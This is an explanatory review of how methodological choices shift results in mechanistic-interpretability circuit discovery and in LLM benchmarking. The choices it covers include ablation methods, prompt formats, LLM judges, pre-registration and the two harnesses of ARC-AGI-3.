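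The replacement value is harder to settle. Miller and colleagues found that a second circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, scored much better when they ablated edges with the mean than with resampling. For a third circuit, which recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, ablating the whole model left about 33% accuracy with the mean and 0% with resampling. Using the mean reduces the model to chance among the three sports, while resampling inserts information about an athlete from a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

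### Two correct circuits in one model

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from a written program. One of these models computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The model uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for the position of each character. Each position has the same code whatever the characters are. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input therefore leaves the position code and the output unchanged, and a researcher who does this can correctly conclude that the edge isn't part of the circuit. If the researcher replaces the value with zero instead, the position code disappears and the model fails, so it is also correct to conclude that the edge is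 part of the circuit.

The difference had already distorted an evaluation. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all of which used or approximated resample ablation, but scored them against the circuit required under zero ablation, and the methods seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the resample ablation circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

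The choice of replacement value is therefore at least partly a choice about which question to ask. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the part of the model that determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part intact, so it isolates how the model picks the right name.

### Choosing the harder test

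In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI say that they rejected an ablation method on which their results looked better, a disclosure researchers rarely make. They trained language models in which most weights are zero, hoping that each behaviour would depend on fewer connections. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

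In one task, the code creates a variable called `current` as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between `.add` and `+=`. The test prompts come in pairs that differ only in how the code creates the variable. Activation patching swaps activations between the two prompts in a pair. Because both prompts use the same variable name, swapping the activations of the part of the model that copies the name has no effect. Patching would therefore leave that part out of the circuit, even though the model needs it to look up the right variable.

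Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments activation patching made it "substantially easier to get good scores" but gave unsatisfying circuits. They chose mean ablation because it gave more complete circuits. The 16-fold figure is therefore conditional on mean ablation, and readers know that the choice was not made to make the figure look better.

"Mean ablation" also varies with the data used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built like the IOI prompts, which keeps whatever those sentences have in common. Gao and colleagues averaged over all their pretraining data, which removes much more.

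Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. One of its conditions is that a component outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text without changing the result. This condition was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test for their early circuits. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unnatural activations should usually hurt performance. This is plausible for their measure, the model's loss on the task, but would be a riskier assumption for logit difference, where Miller and colleagues found that ablating everything outside the circuit can push the score above 100%.

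### How much circuits vary with the data

Some disagreement between circuits has sources other than unresolved choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit search as estimation from a sample of prompts. An edge's importance on one prompt is the change in output when the edge's value on a corrupted prompt replaces its normal value. Search methods average this importance over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

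In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact importance across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact calculation is slow, so researchers usually approximate importance using gradients. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts by redrawing each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and repeating the search. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. This part of the problem is random variation, which more prompts should reduce.

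Changing the search settings can have a larger effect. On a task where the answer must be a year later than the one in the prompt, two configurations produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly the better account.

The IOI results on the same model are weaker evidence. One pair of circuits shared only one edge, but both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so there is little point in asking which is right. A third configuration found the same six edges as one of that pair but had an error of 82%, presumably because it also ablated the rest of the model differently.

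Méloux and colleagues caution that, although one would expect unstable circuits if many circuits explained the behaviour equally well, limited data and approximation errors could also produce them.

### A multiverse of 15,840 configurations

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran the largest test so far of how these choices combine. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

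The study uses GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. The grid has seven search objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Every option comes from a published implementation. Only five of the ablation methods use a corrupted prompt, so ablation method and corrupted prompt together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, and the full grid has 18,480 configurations. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold rule, and the remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit.

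A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine short statements about where the behaviour is (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The chance that two configurations give different statements (the flip rate) was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the behaviour is in early layers and distributed, came from 41.1% of configurations (the modal share). The second most common, that it is in late layers and sparse, came from 28.5%.

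Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, while standardising any other single choice left it above 70%. Mahale concludes that standardising one choice would not fix the problem. However, the interaction between ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size mattered a great deal. Standardising both might therefore reduce the flip rate much more than standardising either one, but we can't tell from Mahale's results for single choices whether it would.

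### How circuit size distorted the pooled figures

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the model. A claim about a circuit includes its size, so any setting that changes the size can change the claim even if the location stays the same. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%.

The comparison with chance also reversed depending on circuit size. As a baseline, Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same program. The table shows some of the results.

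| Edges in the circuit | Configurations | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs of equal size | 7,561 | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| All pairs | 7,561 | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Discovered circuits look less stable than random ones when all pairs are pooled, but more stable among pairs of equal size. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's components, so the program always gives it the same description. Large random circuits therefore look perfectly stable although they contain no information about the task. Mahale had registered the pooled comparison and so reports it, but does not treat its direction as a finding.

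The 27.5% flip rate among circuits of equal size has a similar weakness. It includes 2,692 configurations with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never disagree with others of their size. Leaving them out raises the rate to about 45%, calculated from Mahale's counts. Discovered circuits are also more stable than random ones up to 200 edges but less stable from 500 to 2,000. No single number describes these differences well, so the breakdown by size is the study's most useful result.

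The 73.2% figure is still relevant to the original question because two analysts who chose their settings separately would often get circuits of different sizes, which would also make their statements differ. The lower figure is how often they would disagree if their circuits were first matched in size.

Both figures also depend on which configurations the threshold rule kept. It discarded 0.3% of those scored by comprehensiveness (the damage from removing the circuit) and 77.9% of those scored by sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the usable configurations instead of the planned 25%.

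### The filability rule

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether an explanation is stable enough to file. The analyst declares the defensible configurations and a tolerance $\alpha$, and the explanation is "filable" if the modal share is at least $1-\alpha$. The observed share of 41.1% fails at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, since even the loosest requires 80%. The simplest statement Mahale tested, which had only two possible versions, also failed at all three, with a modal share of 72.9%.

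A regulator can apply the rule without deciding which ablation method is right, but an explanation can pass by being uninformative. The 2,067 configurations with 10,000 edges all give the same statement, so on their own they would pass at any tolerance, and so would random circuits of that size. Mahale's counts also imply that these very large circuits supply most of the 41.1%. A modal share needs to be reported with a random baseline, and even then agreement wouldn't show that the statement is true.

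This evidence comes from one study by one author, who tested one small model on one task and discarded more than half of the configurations. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared on August 12, 2026. Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible ablation methods, but the rate would fall if the added methods agreed with the most common statement.

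### Could different circuits be one mechanism?

A model may contain several routes that do the same job, and a search method may pick a different one each time. The circuits would then differ even though the mechanism stayed the same, and a high flip rate would exaggerate the disagreement.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best evidence for this. They had five models from the open Pythia family copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. They chose the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. Using three datasets per condition, they extracted 75 circuits across the five models. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, barely below the 0.39 for circuits from the same band.

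They then added the edges that appeared for only one band to the core of edges found for every band. Extra edges specialised for rare words, for example, should mainly help with rare words. But the average gain on the other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, depending on the model. The researchers also trained small models that used two different rules, and the same kind of tests detected the difference. This check makes the failure to find specialisation in the Pythia models more informative.

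The small advantage that remained for an edge's own band was statistically significant with resample ablation but not with mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that resampling created the advantage. Their figures only weakly support this, because in the three largest models the advantage was larger, though less certain, with mean ablation (6.9 points against 2.8 in Pythia-1B, for example). The core of shared edges also nearly stopped working under mean ablation in those models, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

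Mahale replies that the IOI circuits do not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7%. The circuits therefore agreed barely more often than circuits with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would.

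This reply is weaker than it looks. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is barely better than chance if the task is to pick one of two names. Circuits that can't do the task don't show that the model does it in several ways. Two circuits with 95% accuracy agree on most prompts, so a low kappa means only that their few mistakes fall on different prompts. Slightly different routes through the same mechanism could produce that pattern.

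Raw agreement isn't much evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, so they would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The gains on other bands are much better evidence of a shared mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method itself, including the ablation. In the compiled model, the two circuits had to do different things because the ablations differed. Finding one mechanism across rare and common words therefore doesn't show that circuits found with zero and resample ablation share one. To test that, researchers could take circuits that all perform the task well and check whether the edges found with one ablation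 method also help when they score the circuit with another.

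## Prompt, scoring and judge settings in language-model benchmarks

A multiple-choice benchmark supplies the questions and correct answers, but whoever runs it still has to choose the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and a way to read the model's answer. Benchmarks with open-ended answers often also require choosing a second language model to act as the judge. These choices can change which model wins, although some published reversals are really ties or depend on settings that are hard to defend.

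Two studies from 2024, described in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), had already found that wording alone can change scores. Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and accuracy changed enough to reorder models. Mizrahi and colleagues tested many paraphrases of each task's instructions and argued for reporting the whole distribution of scores, since one prompt gives only one point from it.

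### A grid of 26 configurations

Parupudi compared several of these choices on the same questions. Twelve open-weight chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, each answered 3,679 four-option questions from four benchmarks under 26 configurations.

In 24 of the configurations, the model writes up to eight tokens and a program searches them for a letter or digit. These combine six orders of the options with four prompt formats. The other two configurations use likelihood scoring. The model sees only the question, and the researcher calculates how probable the model finds each option as a continuation. If option $o$ has $n$ tokens and $q$ is the question, its score is

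$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, scored 88.0% under the reference configuration, which uses letter labels, the original option order and generated answers. Across the grid, its score ranged from 31% to 89%. Parupudi doesn't name the configuration that produced the 31%, but it probably used likelihood scoring. With the options in their original order, Gemma answered 41.2% of the questions correctly under all four generated-answer formats, so it scored at least 41.2% in each.

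Four models came first under some configuration. The table groups the winners by prompt format.

| Format | Configurations | Winner | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 158 to 206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 187 to 240 |
| Digits | 6 | Qwen3 14B in all six | 91 to 292 |
| "Pick the single best choice" | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3 14B in two | 7 to 27 |
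| Likelihood | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B in one, Mixtral 8x7B in the other | 1 and 3 |

The count of four winners overstates the result. Gemma and Qwen won 24 of the 26 configurations. The other two models won one each, by one and three questions out of 3,679, which are effectively ties. Parupudi makes the same point and reports that the count falls to three without the TruthfulQA benchmark. If any lead under one percentage point (about 37 questions) counts as a tie, Gemma wins 12 configurations, Qwen wins six and eight are undecided.

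As in any grid, these shares depend on how finely the options are divided. Changing the order of the options changed the winner only in the format where Gemma and Qwen were nearly level, so the six orders of a format behave much like one configuration.

#### Scoring method and option order

To compare the choices, Parupudi counted the questions that a model answers correctly under every option of one choice, with the other choices fixed at the reference. The models averaged 75% under the reference configuration. On average, they answered 60% of the questions correctly under all six orders, 40% under all four formats, and 31% under all three scoring methods (generated answers and two likelihood prompts). Scoring lowered the count most for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest options and therefore the fewest opportunities for a right answer to become wrong.

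This is good evidence that evaluators who fix the option order but not the scoring method are controlling the smaller effect. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the likelihood prompts also hide the options. A model asked "Which of these planets is the largest?" may assign the highest probability to "Jupiter" even if Jupiter isn't an option. A researcher could separate the two effects by showing the options and comparing the likelihoods of the letters A to D, but the grid doesn't include that condition.

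### Is likelihood scoring defensible for chat models?

Likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation code, and it never penalises a model for an answer that a program can't parse. Parupudi also cites research in which chat models' probabilities predicted whether their answers were correct, despite being poorly calibrated.

One argument against scoring a chat model by the probability it assigns to each answer option is that its users read the text it writes. Another is that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. If a patient had a heart attack, a model may put most of its probability on "heart attack" and little on "myocardial infarction", the wording in the options.

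Likelihood scoring therefore seems defensible for studying which outputs a model assigns high probability, but much less so for deciding which chat model gives better answers. Because the choice of scoring method mostly changes the question being asked, the two kinds of score don't belong in one count of winners. Parupudi accepts that some readers would drop the two likelihood configurations. Without them, there are two winners instead of four, and Mixtral no longer rises from eleventh place to first.

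The reversal between letters and digits would remain, but it needs a separate check. With the original order, switching from letters to digits cut Gemma's score from 88.0% to at most 60.2%. The drop more likely came from answers that didn't fit the parser or the eight-token limit than from a difference in what the model knew. Parupudi counts unparsed answers as wrong and doesn't report them separately. If they explain the drop, Qwen won at producing a readable digit, which matters to someone whose software has to read the output but is little evidence of which model knows more.

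### Why keeping only stable items produces ties

Parupudi also claims that neighbouring models on the leaderboard are tied once unstable questions are removed. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. On the questions that were stable for both neighbours, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and in the other two the differences cancelled out. Unstable questions accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours.

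The definition makes a tie likely whichever model is better. A stable question favours model A only if A is right all 26 times and B is wrong all 26 times. Suppose A always answers correctly and B picks at random. If B's picks are independent, B is wrong every time with probability $0.75^{26}$, or about 0.0006. The analysis therefore almost certainly drops the question as unstable, even though questions like this show A's advantage. It also drops questions on which a model always picks the first option, because each option comes first in at least one of the six orders. The remaining differences come almost entirely from questions on which B gives the same wrong answer under every prompt.

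The filter also leaves few questions. Gemma led Llama 3.3 70B by 176 questions under the reference configuration, but only 75 questions were stable for both. Even if Gemma had been right and Llama wrong on all 75, unstable questions would still have made up 57% of the gap. Parupudi acknowledges the small samples and claims only that the data don't settle the order. It would be fairer to compare how often each model gets a question right across the defensible configurations, so that 26 out of 26 counts as better than seven out of 26.

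Counting reversals over all the questions is more informative. Mixtral beat Llama 3.2 3B under all 26 configurations, so that ranking is robust within this grid. Qwen3 32B lost to the smaller Qwen3 4B under only one configuration. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B, which were 0.1 points apart under the reference configuration, reversed order under 21.

Ordinary changes of prompt may matter much less than the grid suggests. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a set of routine system prompts, such as "be concise" or "output only the option letter", and scored only generated answers. The standard deviation of a model's overall score across the prompts ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. The top two models averaged 81.9 and 80.1, so a change of prompt could plausibly reverse their order, but the third averaged 70.8 and was unlikely to catch up. The overall score averages three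 benchmarks, which hides some of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a standard deviation of 2.63 overall but 11.07 on one benchmark.

### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks ask a judge model which of two answers is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for each pair. The median was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because most of the disagreement came from a minority of questions. For each judge, the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions, and it reached 56% on one question.

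Yagubyan calls this percentage a flip rate, but it is the share of trials whose verdict differs from the most common one. The chance that two trials disagree is higher. If a judge picks the same answer in 43 of 50 trials, the flip rate is 14%, while two of those trials chosen at random have about a 25% chance of disagreeing.

Much of this variation came from the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced Yagubyan's measure from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

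Yagubyan then reworded the judge's prompt, intending to keep the same meaning, and compared the majority verdicts from 20 trials of each version. The majority changed in five of 20 cases. This may exaggerate the effect of the wording, since another 20 trials of the same prompt can also produce a different majority when the judge is evenly split on a question. Yagubyan didn't repeat the trials with the same prompt to check this. The rewritten prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two versions weren't quite equivalent.

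### Subtracting rerun disagreement

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared eight sets of instructions for a GPT-4.1 judge. The judge evaluated fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts gave a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke ran every setup at least twice at temperature zero.

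Let $D(s,t)$ be the share of prompts whose outcome differs between a run of setup $s$ and a run of setup $t$. The effect of changing the setup is the disagreement beyond what reruns produce:

$$E = D(s,t) - \frac{D(s,s) + D(t,t)}{2}$$

To see why this works, take one prompt and let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the probabilities of outcome $c$ under the two setups. Independent runs of different setups disagree with probability $1-\sum_c p_c q_c$, and two runs of the same setup disagree with probability $1-\sum_c p_c^2$ or $1-\sum_c q_c^2$. Substituting these gives an expected excess of

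$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

This is zero when both setups give each outcome the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Rerunning the default setup changed 21.2% of the outcomes. The table compares it with three setups that each make one change to the instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Change in overall score | Outcomes changed | Average rerun disagreement | Excess, in points |
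|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 |
| Ask for the verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 |

Without the reruns, putting accuracy first would appear to have changed more than a quarter of the outcomes. About three quarters of that figure is disagreement that also occurs when the judge is rerun without that change.

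The small effect of the coding description comes mainly from the maths prompts, which make up about half of the benchmark. Describing a maths problem as coding is a mistake, so that part of the effect doesn't show sensitivity to a defensible choice. On the coding prompts, the excess was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning had a large effect, mostly because it called more ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. This version also dropped several other instructions, so the change can't be attributed to the missing reasoning alone. Its reruns disagreed on only 5.6% of prompts, but that consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, and Yorke had almost no independently verified answers to check them against.

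### Why a ranking can hold while verdicts change

Individual verdicts can change without moving the overall score because the changes go in both directions. Between the first two runs of Yorke's default setup, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Suppose $m$ of $n$ prompts change, and each moves its own score by $\delta$ points in a random direction. The overall score then typically moves by about

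$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{m}}{n}$$

With 105 changes among 496 prompts and $\delta = 25$ (one step on the judge's five-level scale), this comes to about half a point. If all the changes had gone the same way, the score would have moved by 5.3 points. Yorke's three default runs differed by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

A one-point shift can change a model's rank if other models score within a point of it. When Yorke placed the three runs on a leaderboard with 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came eleventh, seventh and eleventh. The individual verdicts matter more when researchers use them as training data or to check particular answers for safety, because the errors then don't cancel out.

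Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found the same pattern with ten candidate models. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts over ten reruns at temperature zero, but the same models took the top places every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Yorke's 21.2% is higher at least partly because the two models in that comparison were chosen to be closely matched, so more prompts were close calls.

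Replacing the judge changed Ayyagari's rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. Of 15 orderings that Ayyagari expected, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge. Ayyagari describes the loss of these four orderings as a second judge overturning a third of them. However, according to the paper's breakdown of the failures, at least one of the four failed because a judge was inconsistent across reruns, so changing judges overturned somewhat less than a third.

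Judges are more reliable when they can compare a response with the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and asked whether another model's response was right. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, and the design of the judge rarely affected it. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own majority verdict as correct for 553 of the questions.

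The judges differed in leniency, the share of their errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors. If about six of these change from wrongly accepting an answer to wrongly rejecting one, the number of accepted answers falls by 12, or two points out of 100. That wouldn't matter in most comparisons but could reverse a close one.

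### Rules for choosing between agents

Comparisons between agents depend on the same kinds of choice. In one set of web tasks that Wei-Jung Huang analysed, human experts narrowly judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most successful agent, at 33.9% to GPT-4o's 32.8%, while GPT-4o-mini as judge favoured GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini also accepted 18% of the attempts that the experts had marked as failures. Expert judgement defines success on this benchmark, so GPT-4o-mini's ranking is better treated as a measurement error than as a second defensible answer.

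Run settings can change an agent's score more than ARC Prize's two harnesses did. OpenAI's o4-mini solved between 42.1% and 98.9% of the telecom tasks in tau2-bench, depending on which of four run modes the evaluators used.

The choice of what to reward can also change which agent comes first. Huang scored four agents on tau2-bench with

$$U = S - \lambda C$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $C$ is the cost in dollars per attempt, and $\lambda$ is the amount of success that one dollar is worth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first if cost doesn't matter. Once a dollar counts for more than about 5.1 percentage points of success, o4-mini ranks first.

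The switching point has no uncertainty interval, and no two of the four agents differed clearly on success alone, so neither agent is clearly better. The example still shows a choice between different questions, because no number of test runs can establish how much a dollar is worth to a company.

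## Agreeing on one setting before the results are seen

Researchers who can't run every defensible configuration can commit to one before they know which method it favours. This stops them from choosing a configuration based on its result, but it doesn't show whether another method would have won under a different configuration.

### Three ways to commit

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, experiments and planned analysis before running anything. Readers can then compare the finished paper with the plan and see whether the researcher dropped a benchmark or changed the metric. Bell and Kampman (2021) recommend it in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* as a guard against selective reporting, p-hacking and "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). In machine learning, HARKing can mean trying several ideas on a benchmark and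 publishing only the most promising.

With a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the experiments and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are. This also prevents publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more often than negative ones.

Pre-registration is awkward for exploratory work because nobody knows the best learning rate for a new model in advance. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the tuning procedure instead, or running preliminary experiments and keeping them clearly separate from the test of the hypothesis.

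Blind analysis lets researchers look at the data before choosing how to analyse it, but hides the outcome. Suppose a researcher has to read some outputs from methods A and B to write sensible scoring code. A colleague can remove the names and shuffle the order of the two answers separately for each question. The researcher can then decide whether to accept "about 12" without knowing which method benefits. Labelling all of A's answers X and all of B's Y would protect less well, because the researcher could still try several rules and keep the one with the largest gap between X and Y. Even shuffling fails if the researcher can recognise a method by its writing style.

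A common protocol is a set of settings that everyone in a field, or on a leaderboard, agrees to use. Without one, two research groups can each pre-register a different configuration and get opposite results. A common protocol still lets a company test many models and publish the best, as happened on Chatbot Arena even though every model went through the same voting procedure.

### What a fixed setting gains, and what it leaves open

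A researcher who commits to one configuration before seeing the results can't pick the one with the largest lead, which removes that source of selection bias. Running one configuration also costs less than running several. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. The twelve runs cost about $359,000. The main run alone cost about $26,000, which was still above the $10,000 limit for a single run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

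The third advantage, comparability, is easy to mistake for accuracy. Suppose the defensible configurations are similar enough for an average over them to make sense. Let $\mu$ be A's average lead, $b_j$ the amount by which configuration $j$ shifts that lead, and $e$ the error in one experiment. The measured lead is

$$D_j = \mu + b_j + e$$

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors 1 point, two labs that pick configurations independently will typically differ by $\sqrt{2(3^2+1^2)} \approx 4.5$ points. If both use the same configuration, the shift $b_j$ cancels and they typically differ by only about 1.4 points. But if the agreed configuration is no better than the others, each lab's result is still typically $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.2$ points from the average $\mu$, the same as when the labs chose independently.

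Bell and Kampman make a similar objection to relying on pre-registration alone. They describe the choices in an analysis as a decision tree with a set of results at each leaf, and point out that a pre-registered conclusion is still "limited to a single leaf". They prefer to see results for all reasonable settings.

The agreed setting can also decide the winner. In Parupudi's multiple-choice grid, Gemma ranked first with letter labels and Qwen ranked first with digits. Standardising a single choice may also leave most of the disagreement in place, as Mahale found in circuit discovery.

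### The two harnesses of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize began by firmly committing to one protocol. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the official leaderboard "will not use a harness". Every model would get the same short system prompt and no tools, so that the scores reflected the model and not how cleverly someone had prepared it for these games.

The paper supports this with an experiment on harnesses that researchers had built around three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On a third game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A gain from a custom harness may not carry over even to other games in the same benchmark, which is a good reason to keep such harnesses off the main leaderboard. But a fixed prompt and a rule about what the model remembers are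 also a harness, so ARC Prize was itself choosing between harnesses, and its choice of memory rule mattered a great deal.

Each game takes many turns. Under the official rules, the model could keep notes it wrote in its replies, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to both rules in July. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations, and its products work the same way. When OpenAI restored these features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

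OpenAI stood to gain from this result, but the complaint was reasonable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, the common protocol put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

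By the time Astra came out on September 3, ARC Prize had two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these are the two features that OpenAI had restored for Sol.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
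| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six and come from different effort levels. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be luck. This hardly affects the comparison of harnesses, because they differ by more than 35 points at every effort level.

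#### What each score is for

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because models from every company face the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is what a software company needs to know if it will use Astra with those features.

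Giving every model the same interface may suit some models much better than others. The Standard comparison is a fair test of how well models perform with a minimal interface, but a less fair test of which company's model would be more useful to a customer.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. The protocol left the effort setting open, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at that setting, so it leads either way. The order is much less clear with developers' own harnesses, since TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia enabled Opus 5 to clear every level. That harness may have been built for these games, so its result can't be fairly compared with Astra's Provider Adapter score without more information.

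OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol doesn't belong there either, because it comes from the public games and the official scores come from hidden ones. The Decoder still compared it with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games. The difference has no obvious correction, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder.

#### How OpenAI and the press used the scores

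OpenAI opens its launch announcement by saying that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, without mentioning the harness there. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort. If OpenAI replaced that figure because 99.9% was higher, it selected by result, though the effect was only 1.3 points, far smaller than the effect of the choice of harness.

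OpenAI also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" because it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That figure also comes from the Provider Adapter. There is a case for using the adapter when comparing Astra with humans, because the people who tested the games could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

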